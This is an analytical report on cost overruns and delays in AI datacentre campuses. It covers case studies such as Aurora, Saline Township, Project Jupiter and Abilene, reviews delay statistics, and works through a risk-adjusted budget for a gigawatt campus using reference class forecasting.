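The 2022 study explains the extreme cases using models of forest fires. In these models, when lightning strikes one cluster of trees, the damage depends on how many other clusters touch it. Similarly, a change to one component of an IT system can force changes in the components that depend on it.

The researchers tested the idea with a simulated project of 300 components, each with a planned cost of one unit. They linked 150 components to between one and five others each, one component to 25 others and another to 75, and left the remaining 148 without links. In each run, the computer picked a component at random and added between 0.1 and 280 units to its cost, with every amount equally likely. It then added the same amount to every component linked to that one, to every component linked to those, and so on until no links remained. The researchers fitted the tail of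 the total costs from 5,000 runs with an exponent of 1.5 (2.5 in their notation).

This shows that links alone can turn evenly spread faults into very uneven project costs. In about half the runs, the fault starts at a component with no links, where even the largest fault can't double the cost of a 300-unit project. A fault that reaches the well-connected components can multiply that cost many times.

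The simulation is poor evidence that real overruns happen this way. The researchers took its maximum fault of 280 from the largest overrun in the data they were trying to explain. Their power law fits only simulated projects that cost more than 28.7 times budget, whereas the real tail starts at twice the budget. About 18% of simulated projects cost more than 28.7 times budget, compared with about 0.3% of real ones on the fitted curve. The fit scored 7%, which the researchers counted as a pass, although the procedure they were following requires 10%. Nobody in the simulation steps in to contain a fault, and the researchers suggest, because the results are similar, that such intervention may achieve little in practice. But the model produces overruns that large about 50 times too often, which is at least as consistent with managers preventing most of them in real projects.

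The evidence that delays spread is better for engineering projects. *Uncovering the fragility of large-scale engineering project networks* (Santolini, Ellinas and Nicolaides, 2020) compared planned and actual task durations in 14 projects. Tasks that missed their planned durations clustered together, and the effect was detectable up to four steps downstream. Projects had more late tasks when the largest deviations hit tasks that many others were waiting for. Some of this may reflect a shared cause, such as one bad contractor, and the study's exponents come from the straight-line method that Goldstein and colleagues criticised.

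Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Activity networks determine project performance*, using data from 77 projects with combined budgets of more than $10 billion. They found that delays spread through the whole network of tasks, not only along the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date. The two papers share an author and a company, Nodes & Links, so they don't independently confirm each other. Even so, an assessor of a campus should ask which tasks have the most others waiting on them, because a small delay there can do more damage than a large one elsewhere.

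### How far an AI cluster resembles these projects

The 2022 sample is a poor match for the computing equipment in an AI campus. More than half the projects were software for supply chains, personnel, or a company's accounts and orders. The median budget was $0.7 million, about a sixth of the price of one of the racks in section 1. The researchers found similar tails in small and large projects, but the largest budget in their sample was $594 million, while the equipment for Van Nieuwerburgh's 200 MW campus costs $5.6 billion.

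The cost of custom software is mostly its developers' time, and nobody knows in advance exactly how much they will need. Chips are sold at a set price, so a company that signs a firm order for 1,000 identical racks knows most of the bill, and the manufacturer carries the risk that making them costs more than expected. The racks are also repeated units, like solar panels. Their cost should therefore have a much thinner tail than that of custom software, although no study in Flyvbjerg's series has tested this on AI clusters.

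Buyers of standard products still have to fit them together. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that 24% of standard software projects ran over by more than a quarter, compared with 18% of all projects. An AI cluster also needs its network, cooling, power and management software to work at once, so a fault in one can leave thousands of finished racks idle.

Such faults are likely to cost more in lost time than in repairs. Suppose the 200 MW campus needs $50 million of custom software and integration work, which ends up costing ten times as much. The extra $450 million is about 5% of the campus's $8.2 billion price. At Epoch AI's annual cost from section 1, a campus of that size would lose the same amount by sitting idle for slightly under four months. Delays have a thinner tail than costs, however. In the 962 IT projects with schedule data, about one in five that reached a given multiple of their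 planned duration went on to reach twice that multiple, compared with two in five for cost.

### Aurora

A supercomputer is more like an AI cluster than a payroll system is. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, has 63,744 graphics processors, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Aurora Exascale Supercomputer Officially Deployed for Research*. That is about three-quarters as many as the 200 MW campus would have. Its speed is measured in petaflops (one petaflop is a million billion calculations per second).

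| | Plan in April 2015 | Plan in March 2019 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 180 petaflops (peak) | 1,000 petaflops | 1,012 petaflops (benchmark) |
| Contract | over $200 million, including a second machine | over $500 million | about $500 million |
| Date | 2018 | 2021 | open to researchers in January 2025 |

The 2015 figures come from Route Fifty's *DOE spending $200M on next-gen supercomputer* (2015), the 2019 figures from the U.S. Department of Energy (2019), and the measured speed from AIwire's *Aurora Supercomputer* (2025).

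The main problem was the chips. Intel, the lead contractor, planned to use a processor it had not yet made. The Next Platform attributes the end of that design in March 2018 largely to problems with Intel's new manufacturing process. Data Center Dynamics reported that the replacement was then delayed when Intel had difficulties with the next process. Frontier, a rival government machine, used AMD chips and avoided that delay.

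Aurora took 117 months from April 2015, 166% longer than the 44 months planned for delivery by the end of 2018. Counting from the 2019 plan, it still took more than twice as long as expected. Both figures slightly overstate the delay because they compare planned delivery with opening to users, which happens some time after delivery.

The contract price rose by about 150% from the 2015 plan, mostly because the scope changed and the government got more than five times the speed. The price appears to have stayed the same after the 2019 plan. Intel took a $300 million write-off in 2021, according to The Next Platform, which suggests that it absorbed much of the extra cost while the laboratory had to wait longer for the system.

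AI companies take a similar risk when they order chips that a manufacturer has announced but not yet produced in volume. They have some protection that Argonne lacked, because many customers buy the same chip, which gives the manufacturer a strong reason to fix problems quickly, and because a campus can often open with the previous generation if its power and cooling systems suit it. A fixed price for the racks would not compensate the owner for months of empty buildings unless the contract also made the supplier pay for delays.

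## How AI datacentres have performed so far

AI companies rarely publish what a finished campus cost, so most of the evidence on cost comes from budgets that changed during the project. There is more evidence on delay, but the firms that collect it disagree about how many projects are late.

### Saline Township

The developer Related Digital is building a campus of just over 1 GW in Saline Township, Michigan, which Oracle will rent and run for OpenAI. The Michigan governor's office announcement, *Gov. Whitmer on Stargate Announcement from OpenAI, Oracle, & Related Digital* (2025), described it only as a multi-billion-dollar project. Bridge Michigan reported that a $63 billion Sandisk project the state had just lost was worth nine times as much, which implies a price of about $7 billion. In December 2025, Michigan Public (2025) relayed a Financial Times report pricing the campus at $10 billion.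 According to that report, funding talks with Blue Owl had stalled over debt terms and possible delays, though one of the companies denied that the project had trouble raising money. In April 2026, Related Digital (2026) announced financing for a $16 billion campus and said construction was on schedule.

The price rose 129% from the first figure and 60% from the second. Neither rise is an overrun yet, because the campus isn't finished. Some of the increase probably comes from costs that the earlier figures left out.

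Neither a larger campus nor the chips explain much of the increase. Reports gave a capacity of about 1 GW throughout. Pitcock (2025), writing for Oracle in *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan*, said the company would equip the buildings itself. A gigawatt of computing equipment would in any case cost far more than $16 billion. Oracle is also paying for the batteries that the local utility will add.

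Financing may account for about $3 billion of the $16 billion. According to Oladimeji (2026), the total consists of $2 billion of equity and $14 billion of bonds that pay 7.5% a year and mature in 2045. Interest on the bonds is $1.05 billion a year, so it adds about $2 billion if investors pay in the full amount at the start and rent begins two years later. Fees and a reserve might add another $1 billion. That leaves $13 billion for construction, which is what Van Nieuwerburgh's unit costs give for a gigawatt of buildings and power connections.

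On these assumptions, financing accounts for about $3 billion of the $9 billion rise. Most of the remaining $6 billion is probably there because the first figure was too low for a gigawatt of buildings, as contractors had done too little work by April 2026 for construction problems to explain much of it. Excluding financing, the cost has risen about 86% from the first figure and 30% from the second. The second figure, $10 billion, is the closest to a budget at the decision to build, so 30% is the best estimate of the overrun to date. The overrun could be lower if the $10 billion left out the power connection.

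### What construction cost indices can explain

General construction inflation had little to do with Saline's rising price. JLL, a property firm, estimated that the average cost of building a datacentre worldwide rose from $7.7 million per megawatt in 2020 to $10.7 million in 2025, or about 7% a year, and forecast $11.3 million for 2026. Turner & Townsend, a construction consultancy, put the increase at 9% in 2024 and 5.5% in 2025. At 7% a year, prices would have risen by about 3.5% in the six months between Saline's announcement and its financing, adding only about $250 million to a $7 billion budget.

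These indices compare the cost of a typical new datacentre from one year to the next, so they don't measure how often projects exceed their budgets. They also exclude the servers. A general price index is still the right choice for converting costs to constant prices, for the reason given in section 1. The datacentre indices are most useful for checking a budget that is a year or two old, before the main contracts are signed. Both firms sell advice to developers, but they also compete on the accuracy of their estimates, so there is no obvious reason to expect bias in either direction.

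### Project Jupiter

A change of power plant raised the cost of Project Jupiter, a campus of about 2.5 GW in New Mexico, near the Texas border. The developers, STACK Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets, have talked of investing up to $165 billion, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026). Oracle will be the tenant and provide computing for OpenAI.

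The first design had two gas-turbine plants. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) traces the permit applications. The proposed limit for each plant was just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which much stricter rules apply. The state's environment department replied that the plants were capable of emitting up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which should emit about 37 tons in total.

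Analysts put the cost of the fuel cells at about $8 billion, billions more than the turbines, according to Wallstreetcn's *Data Center Costs Soar! Is Oracle Facing Another Setback?* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information. Nobody has published the exact difference. At 2.45 GW, $8 billion is about $3,270 per kilowatt, compared with the $2,157 that BloombergNEF found for combined-cycle gas plants in 2025. This suggests a difference of about $2.7 billion, but the estimate is rough because the developers had planned smaller, simpler turbines than those in combined-cycle plants.

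The extra cost counts as an overrun because the developers needed the fuel cells to deliver the campus they had promised. It is less than 2% of the $165 billion total, but that total almost certainly includes several years of chips. It is about 8% of the roughly $32 billion that buildings and power connections for 2.45 GW would cost. Oracle has since raised the order to 2.8 GW, and an assessor would need to know whether the additional units are spares, whose cost belongs in the overrun, or will power a larger campus. Regulators have also added to Oracle's costs elsewhere, as with transmission lines in Wisconsin.

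Fuel cells still need gas, and the 17-mile pipeline that would bring it is late. In March and again in July 2026, New Mexico's land commissioner refused to let the pipeline cross state land. The pipeline company has moved the pipeline's opening date from 15 August 2026 to 1 February 2027. Oracle is considering trucking in gas, according to Gentin's *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (2026). Trucked gas costs about four times as much as pipeline gas, and Oracle already uses it at a site near Salt Lake City (Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026)).

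The pipeline would carry up to 400 million cubic feet of gas a day, which would cost $1.2 million at $3 per thousand cubic feet. Quadrupling the price would add $3.6 million a day, or $1.3 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that a finished campus of this size would cost about $21 billion a year if it stood idle, so buying gas at the higher price would cost far less than leaving the campus unused. But trucks could probably supply only the first phase, because the full volume would take a very large number of deliveries every day.

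The length of the delay depends on whose dates one uses. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power until 2029, because federal regulators have opened a full review of the pipeline and the pipeline company says it has no other workable route. The state's attorney general has also called the review "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*). Oracle's date looks very optimistic, because in mid-October 2026 the developers had not started building the power plant and were still waiting for an air permit (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). Power could still arrive before 2029 if the state and the pipeline company reach an agreement.

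### Abilene

The developer Crusoe and two partners announced a $15 billion venture to build 1.2 GW in Abilene, Texas, at the first campus in OpenAI's Stargate datacentre programme (RCR Wireless' *Crusoe secures $11.6bn for OpenAI's Stargate DC in Texas*). That is $12.5 billion per gigawatt. Crusoe's chief executive later told students that its datacentres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants (Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*), which is 54% more.

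The true increase may be much smaller. If the later figure is per gigawatt of server power, the original budget was about $15 billion per gigawatt on the same basis. If the original budget also left out the gas plants, about $2.2 billion should be subtracted from the later figure. With both corrections, the increase is 13%. Cleanview puts the typical cost of a building with power but no chips at $9–11 billion per gigawatt, which suggests that Abilene was expensive, but not that it went over budget.

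Crusoe finished the first two buildings at Abilene in 12 months, the fastest that Cleanview has recorded. It started the third and fourth in March 2025 and planned to finish them in a year, but they were still not running in June 2026, so they had taken at least 25% longer than planned. The campus also went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of faults in power and cooling equipment. A campus that Amazon was building for Anthropic in Indiana, using grid power, reached 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. Two campuses are too few to show whether on-site generation is slower in general, and Cleanview was promoting its own study of on-site power.

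### What usually happens to a plan

Individual campuses make the news partly because something went wrong. For a broader view, economists at the US Federal Reserve used records of American datacentre projects since 2003 from Dodge, a construction data company (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*). Of 1,711 projects with a known outcome, sponsors abandoned 33% before construction began. The economists counted a project as abandoned if it had spent four years in planning without starting. The share abandoned in individual years ranged from about 20% to 45%.

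| | All projects | Projects over $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned before construction | 33% | 30% |
| Average time from plan to start | 11 months | 15 months |
| Average time to build | 9 months | 20 months |

Large projects that go ahead take almost three years on average from entering the records to completion. One in ten takes more than 37 months to start. Few large projects have been built as fast as a developer promises when it announces a new gigawatt campus for next year.

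The study also estimated how reliably plans had turned into spending in the past, then applied those rates to the plans that existed in September 2025 in 1,000 simulations. On average, investment reached an annual rate of $370 billion by the second quarter of 2026, and 90% of the simulations fell between about $240 billion and $450 billion. Epoch AI's figure of 1.4% of GDP for the first quarter of 2026 corresponds to roughly $440 billion a year, though the comparison is loose because the definitions differ and equipment prices have risen. Even so, investment appears to have been made at least as fast as the historical rates implied, which is hard to reconcile with widespread cancellations across the industry.

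The economists also found that the recorded value of a project showed no strong tendency to rise or fall during construction. This is weak evidence that datacentres rarely overrun, because the recorded value is an estimate that nobody has to update or replace with the final bill. Only 48 projects over $250 million had both a start and a completion date, the median large project cost $480 million, and almost none resembled a gigawatt campus.

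### How many projects are late

*The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026), from Oxford University's Smith School, gives a widely quoted estimate of the shortfall. It compares the capacity that forecasters expected with the capacity that developers delivered, mostly in 2024.

| Market | Expected | Delivered | Share delivered | Weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
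| North America, main markets | over 3,000 MW | 1,749 MW | 58% | The expected figure covers construction activity, some of it probably due later |
| Five main European cities | 467 MW | 244 MW | 52% | The delivered figure covers only nine months |
| Europe | 937 MW | 655 MW | 70% | The figures appear to come from different years |
| Asia-Pacific | about 4,200 MW | 1,600 MW | 38% | The expected figure is the yearly average of a projection to 2030 |

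None of these percentages measures how late projects are. If datacentres take 20 months to build and work starts at a steady pace, about 60% of the capacity under construction will open within a year even when every project is on time, almost exactly the North American result. The five European cities would have reached 70% of the forecast if developers had kept up the same pace for the rest of the year. In a fast-growing market, the first year of a six-year projection should fall below the six-year average.

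The Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) goes further than the table supports. The paper is right that companies announce far more than they build, but its percentages are not a suitable discount to apply to a particular campus. Marex, a financial services firm that trades commodities for its clients, funds the research programme and employs one of the paper's three authors.

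The claim that half of all projects are late comes largely from Sightline Climate, a firm that sells market research. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, Sightline expected about 12 GW of datacentre capacity to open in the United States in 2026 but found only about 5 GW under construction. The reasoning is sound if the figures are right, because a large datacentre that is not under construction by spring is very unlikely to open by December.

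Knuhtsen and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, think both figures are wrong. They say the 12 GW figure comes from taking speculative announcements at face value, and that Sightline mainly tracks large public projects, often from inexperienced developers. They also say satellite images show that the two biggest hyperscalers alone have more than 5 GW under construction on sites they are building for themselves. Over the six months to June 2026, SemiAnalysis changed its year-end forecast of hyperscalers' own capacity by about 1%, and of leased capacity by less than 5%.

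A count based on announcements will miss much of what hyperscalers build quietly. But a stable forecast doesn't show that projects are on time. SemiAnalysis had already replaced many developers' dates with later ones of its own, so its forecast didn't need to change when those projects slipped. It also cites as a success its prediction that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW running at the end of 2026, but in June this matched only the company's own guidance, not actual capacity. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to technology companies and investors, so it gains from showing that free estimates are poor.

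The two firms mostly answer different questions. SemiAnalysis's method is better for a grid planner who needs to know how much capacity will open in total. Sightline's figure is closer to what a lender needs when assessing a little-known developer's announced opening date, although the lender would learn more by checking whether the developer has a grid connection and has ordered transformers.

Counts of troubled projects are even harder to interpret. According to the Korean news site iNews24, the Financial Times reported in October 2026 that a regulatory data firm had found at least 47 large American projects that year that were delayed or withdrawn, or that failed to win approval. The count has no total to compare it with. Brandsaas and colleagues' records contain 521 new plans from the first nine months of 2025, and a little under half were probably worth more than $250 million. If the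 data firm used a similar threshold, 47 would be about a fifth of the large plans from those nine months. That would be below the usual abandonment rate, even though the count includes delays.

Dollar totals have the same problem. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* puts projects cancelled or delayed in the first quarter of 2026 at $130 billion. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, gives $64 billion for plans halted in the third quarter. The $130 billion includes delays, so the lower figure doesn't mean that things improved.

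### Why projects run late

Getting power is usually the slowest part of a datacentre project. A developer can build a datacentre in 18 to 24 months, but Ansar and colleagues report waits of up to seven years for a grid connection in Northern Virginia, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report seven to ten years for several cities. Some finished buildings in Silicon Valley have stood empty while the utility upgrades its network. Developers who generate power on site avoid the queue but need an air permit and a gas supply, as at Project Jupiter.

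Electrical equipment is scarce as well. Transformers used to arrive in weeks but now take two to three years, according to Ansar and colleagues. One component of large transformers has a lead time of three to five years, and a manufacturer needs two to three years to expand a factory. Buyers therefore pay deposits to hold a place in the queue, often 10% to 15% for on-site power systems. This favours hyperscalers, which can order equipment before they have settled on a site. A paid deposit is much better evidence of a buyer's commitment than a letter of intent.

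Labour is also scarce. In December 2025 Oracle delayed some datacentres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of shortages of workers and materials, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Delays Some Data Center Projects for OpenAI to 2028* (2025). Many of the projects need the same electricians at the same time, so hiring more for one campus may slow another.

Local opposition rarely stops a project that already has money and permits. More often it ends early proposals or persuades developers to withdraw and try a friendlier county. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that Maine, whose governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide datacentre ban, had less than 5 MW planned. But opposition can add months of hearings, and Jupiter's permit applications drew about 7,155 comments.

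Some projects run late mainly because their schedules were unrealistic. The neocloud Nebius hired DataOne to build a campus in New Jersey, and DataOne aimed to finish the first 50 MW in four months, although it had never built a datacentre in the United States. Suppliers delivered late, and fitting the cooling equipment took longer than putting up the building. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the work took 10 to 11 months, which is at least 150% longer than planned but still faster than most large datacentres.

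### Telling the outcomes apart

The same headline about a "troubled" campus can describe several different events, and they lead to very different losses.

| What happened | How to recognise it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Overrun | The promised buildings and power cost more | Extra cost, as a share of the budget at the decision to build |
| Delay | Work or permitting continues, but the opening date moves | Extra months, as a share of the planned duration |
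| Cancellation | The sponsor withdraws its applications, ends contracts or sells the site | Money spent that it can't recover |
| Duplicate application | One company applies in several places for a single project | Usually only fees and deposits |

Delay adds to a developer's costs when the lease includes penalties for late delivery. 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Data Center Delay Penalties Hit $5M a Day* (2026) reports that tenants now ask for more than $5 million a day, up from about $1 million earlier in 2026. At that rate, a seven-month delay would cost a developer over $1 billion. The penalty is an overrun for the developer but only a transfer between two parties for the campus as a whole, so an assessor shouldn't count it twice.

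A datacentre project can lose a tenant without being cancelled. In March 2026 Oracle and OpenAI dropped plans to lease a large expansion at Abilene, while Crusoe went on building the original site (Insurance Journal, 2026). Microsoft then reportedly agreed to take 700 MW there (Shih, 2026). A tally of cancelled plans might include the expansion even though another customer took the space.

Duplicate applications inflate the totals most. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator had requests for more than 410 GW of new connections for large users, almost five times the grid's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 GW of the datacentre requests as phantom demand. Applying is cheap, so developers can request power at several sites and build on whichever connects first. Texas now requires applicants to pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and prove that they control the site, and speculative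 requests have slowed. When a developer withdraws a surplus request, no campus is lost and the power it had reserved becomes available to others.

To assess a single project, Knuhtsen and colleagues suggest checking whether the developer has secured the land, arranged a definite source of power and obtained its permits. They consider a project past its riskiest stage once it has at least two of the three. This is a sensible first check, but it could have misled someone assessing Jupiter in early 2026. They could have given the campus credit for its land and detailed power plan, yet the air permit and the pipeline route held it up. If a project lacks a permit for its only source of power, that should outweigh having the land and a power source arranged.

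### The missing final costs

An assessor most needs the budget at the decision to build and the final cost for a set of finished AI campuses, and none of these sources provides that. The figures for Saline are early reports and a financing total, those for Jupiter are analysts' estimates made public through paywalled reporting, and the latest figure for Abilene comes from a remark to students. The Federal Reserve's data come closest, but they contain planned values and few large completed projects. Hyperscalers pay for many campuses out of their own cash and usually publish only company-wide spending.

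Lenders and regulators can sometimes get better data than the public. A lender can require the developer's monthly cost reports for earlier campuses, including the first approved budget, as a condition of its loan. A utility regulator can ask for the same records on substations and power plants that customers may have to pay for. Without these records, the overrun on a gigawatt campus can only be inferred from other kinds of projects.

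## Working out a risk-adjusted budget for one campus

Reference class forecasting (section 1) is the usual way to turn the record of other projects into a budget. An assessor measures how far similar projects exceeded their budgets, then adds a percentage, called an uplift, to the new budget to cut the chance of an overrun to a level the investor can accept.

### From a psychology paper to a Treasury rule

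Kahneman and Tversky proposed the idea in 1979 as a remedy for the planning fallacy. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells an example from Kahneman's career. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel expected to take 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

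In 2003 the British Treasury told departments to correct their estimates for optimism, using data from past projects. The government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* supplies generic percentages for departments that have no better data. In 2004 the Department for Transport published uplifts that Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi had calculated from completed projects. A road needs an uplift of 15% to bring the chance of an overrun down to 50%, and 32% to bring it down to 20%. For rail, the uplifts are 40% and 57%. A motorway estimated at £100 million therefore gets a budget of £132 million if the department will accept a one-in-five chance of an overrun.

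The engineering firm Arup made the first recorded use of the uplifts in October 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter's base estimate was £255 million, or about £320 million with the 25% it had added for risk. The rail uplifts gave £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. Arup warned that even these figures were probably low, because the uplifts assume a more advanced plan than Edinburgh had. The tram opened in 2014 and cost about £628 million in 2004 prices. The route had changed, so the comparison is rough, but the uplifts appear to have raised the estimate by far too little.

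### How well the method has worked

Most tests apply the method to projects that have already finished. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 39 large British transport projects whose sponsors had used the method to set the budget. Their average overrun was 5%, compared with 38% in an earlier Treasury study of 50 public projects. Part of the difference is probably due to the choice of projects, because 35 of the 39 were road schemes, which overrun less than most public works.

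Park's comparison with 68 American transport projects is more convincing. The American sponsors used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for each cost thousands of times to produce a range of totals. Their budgets should have been enough for 70% of the projects, but only 53% stayed within them. The British budgets aimed for 50% and achieved 62%. Chance alone would produce a British result that good about one time in ten, but the American shortfall is much too large for chance. Park's data are therefore better evidence that the American budgets were too low than that the British uplifts were exactly right. Individual results still varied widely, and one British project ran 176% over budget.

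In *Reference class forecasting* (2025), Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 papers and found mostly favourable results for the method. In a study of 420 Turkish public buildings, it gave the best forecasts before the design was complete, and statistical models did better afterwards. Iceland's road authority had little to gain from the method because its estimates were already accurate. In *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (2019), Themsen followed a Danish public project worth several billion kroner and concluded that the method had not improved the project's estimates, because the people applying it had interests of their own.

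A study of 57 hydroelectric projects financed by the World Bank found that budget uplifts would have stopped some worthwhile dams as well as some loss-making ones.

### A budget for one gigawatt

Suppose a company decides to build a campus with 1 GW of server power for $50 billion. It budgets $32 billion for chips and servers, $15 billion for buildings and electrical gear, and $3 billion for on-site generation. An uplift multiplies any mistake in the original budget, so the assessor should first compare that budget with published figures.

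| Cost per gigawatt | Total | Computing equipment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed campus | $50bn | $32bn | $18bn |
| Foxconn, reported by Wccftech | $47bn | $32.4bn | $14.6bn |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, converted to server power | $49.2bn | $33.6bn | $15.6bn |
| Epoch AI | $44bn | $30bn | $14bn |
| BofA | $49bn | $38.2bn | $10.8bn |

The assumed total is at the upper end of the table, partly because it includes a power plant. Bernstein's October 2026 range is lower, at $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion depending on the chips, according to 东方财富网's *海外研选* (2026). If Bernstein's figures are per gigawatt of site power, the top of its range equals about $47 billion per gigawatt of server power.

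The $15 billion for buildings is harder to check. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* forecasts $11.3 million per megawatt, excluding the tenant's technical fit-out, which can add up to $25 million per megawatt. *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that buildings for dense AI equipment can cost $20 million per megawatt or more, which would be at least $20 billion for this campus. An assessor who finds that figure more realistic should correct the budget itself rather than cover the difference with a larger uplift.

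The $3 billion for generation is tight. A gigawatt of servers needs about 1.2 GW including cooling. Gas turbines to supply that, with no spare units, would cost $2.6 billion at the 2025 average price. Fuel cells would cost $3.9 billion at Project Jupiter's approximate price.

The next step is to split the budget into parts and choose a reference class for each. The example assumes a firm order for the chips and gives them no uplift, for the reasons in section 3. The reference class for the power plant is other fossil-fuel plants. In Flyvbjerg's database, 15% of those ran more than 50% over budget, so a 50% uplift would leave about a 15% chance of an overrun. Accepting a 20% chance allows a slightly smaller uplift, and 40% is a reasonable guess if the developer has fixed the price of the turbines and their installation.

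Nobody has published a distribution of overruns for AI datacentre buildings. The Treasury's range for building projects is 4% to 51%, and the price of the Saline Township campus had already risen about 30% before much of it was built. An uplift of 40% is a judgement between those figures, intended to leave roughly a 20% chance of exceeding the budget.

The assessor also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Flyvbjerg recommends accepting a 50% chance of an overrun only for investors who are willing to take a lot of risk or who own many projects, so that savings on one can pay for overruns on another. A single project with no other source of money needs a budget with an 80% to 90% chance of being enough. A lender to a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to own just one campus, should therefore use the 80% to 90% level. The 50% level may be too risky even for a hyperscaler with many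 campuses, because they compete for the same turbines and electricians, so several are likely to run over together.

These curves are easy to misread. Flyvbjerg's own example gives a £300 million metro a budget of £504 million for an 80% chance of staying within it, but £504 million is the budget for a 90% chance. The 57% uplift for an 80% chance gives £471 million.

With the uplifts chosen, the sum is simple:

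Risk-adjusted budget = $32bn + ($15bn × 1.4) + ($3bn × 1.4) = $57.2bn

The uplift adds $7.2 billion, or 14% of the original budget. Adding the uplifts for the buildings and the power plant is probably about right, because the two share suppliers and workers. If their overruns were independent, the sum would be slightly too cautious, since both would rarely go badly wrong at once.

Developers often argue that they are better than the reference class. Kahneman and Tversky's answer was to move the developer's guess most of the way back towards the class average:

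Adjusted overrun = class average + r × (developer's guess − class average)

Here r runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well such guesses have predicted results. If the class average overrun is 30%, the developer expects 5%, and r is 0.2, the adjusted figure is 25%. According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), lowering an uplift without objective evidence can bring the optimism back. For a campus, good evidence would be a signed fixed-price contract or transformers already on site.

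### The price of a year's delay

A year's delay can cost more than a 40% overrun on the buildings and power plant. Suppose the company has spent its whole $50 billion budget and then waits a year for a grid connection or a permit. If its capital costs 8% a year, the wait costs $4 billion in financing. If it writes the chips off over six years, it also loses a sixth of their $32 billion value, or $5.3 billion. The total is $9.3 billion, which is 19% of the budget, or nearly $800 million a month.

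This is a slightly high estimate. Another way to price the year is to spread the cost of the chips, with interest, over six equal payments:

Annual payment = cost × 8% ÷ (1 − 1.08^−6)

This gives $6.9 billion for the chips. Financing for the buildings and the power plant adds $1.4 billion, bringing the year's cost to $8.4 billion after rounding, or 17% of the budget. The first method gives a higher figure because it charges interest on the full price of the chips, as an owner would pay in the first year.

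The result depends most on how long the chips stay useful. The first method gives $14.7 billion with a three-year life and $8.6 billion with a seven-year life. Foxconn's figures, as reported by Wccftech, imply depreciation of about $7.8 billion a year per gigawatt. That equals the whole $47 billion divided by six years, or the cost of the racks alone divided by just over four years.

An unplugged chip doesn't wear out, so a delay uses up chip life only if newer chips make the old ones less valuable whether or not they are running. If wear alone limited a chip's life, the delay would cost only the $4 billion in financing. If chips lose value fastest when new, the lost chip life would be worth more than $5.3 billion, because the company misses their most valuable year. The second case seems more likely while Nvidia keeps releasing much faster systems.

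The financing cost belongs in the reserve because most of it has to be paid in cash. With the 40% overrun and a year's interest on it, the company could need up to $61.8 billion. The lost chip life is instead a fall in the value of the equipment, which matters most to a lender whose loan is secured on the chips.

Buying the chips in stages cuts the cost of delay considerably. Campuses usually open one building at a time, so a company can order each batch to arrive when its hall is nearly ready. The table assumes the company has already spent the $18 billion for everything except the chips.

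| Chips bought before a one-year delay | Financing | Lost chip life | Total | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ($32bn) | $4.0bn | $5.3bn | $9.3bn | 19% |
| Half ($16bn) | $2.7bn | $2.7bn | $5.4bn | 11% |
| A quarter ($8bn) | $2.1bn | $1.3bn | $3.4bn | 7% |
| None | $1.4bn | – | $1.4bn | 3% |

Staging works only if the company can postpone its orders. Chip suppliers may demand deposits or fixed delivery dates, and a buyer who gives up a place in the queue may wait a long time for another. An assessor should therefore read the chip contract as well as the construction schedule. A company with several campuses has an advantage because it can send the chips to whichever site has power.

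### How the choice of class changes the answer

The 40% uplift is the least certain number in the example. This table applies other plausible figures to the same $18 billion.

| Source of the uplift | Uplift | Extra cost | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular projects, average | 12% | $2.2bn | 4% |
| Fossil power stations, average | 18% | $3.2bn | 6% |
| Saline Township so far | 30% | $5.4bn | 11% |
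| Judgement used above | 40% | $7.2bn | 14% |
| Treasury range for buildings, top | 51% | $9.2bn | 18% |
| Non-modular projects, average | 54% | $9.7bn | 19% |

As section 3 showed, an average overrun is not a safe reserve. But if the price of the chips is fixed, the extra cost in the table is between about 4% and 19% of the total for any reasonable class.

Treating the chips as an ordinary IT project would change the answer far more. The average overrun of 80% from section 3 would add $25.6 billion on the chips alone, and the Treasury's range for IT development, 10% to 200%, would add between $3.2 billion and $64 billion. The width of that range suggests that IT projects are a poor reference class for the chips, as does the difference between buying custom software and buying finished racks.

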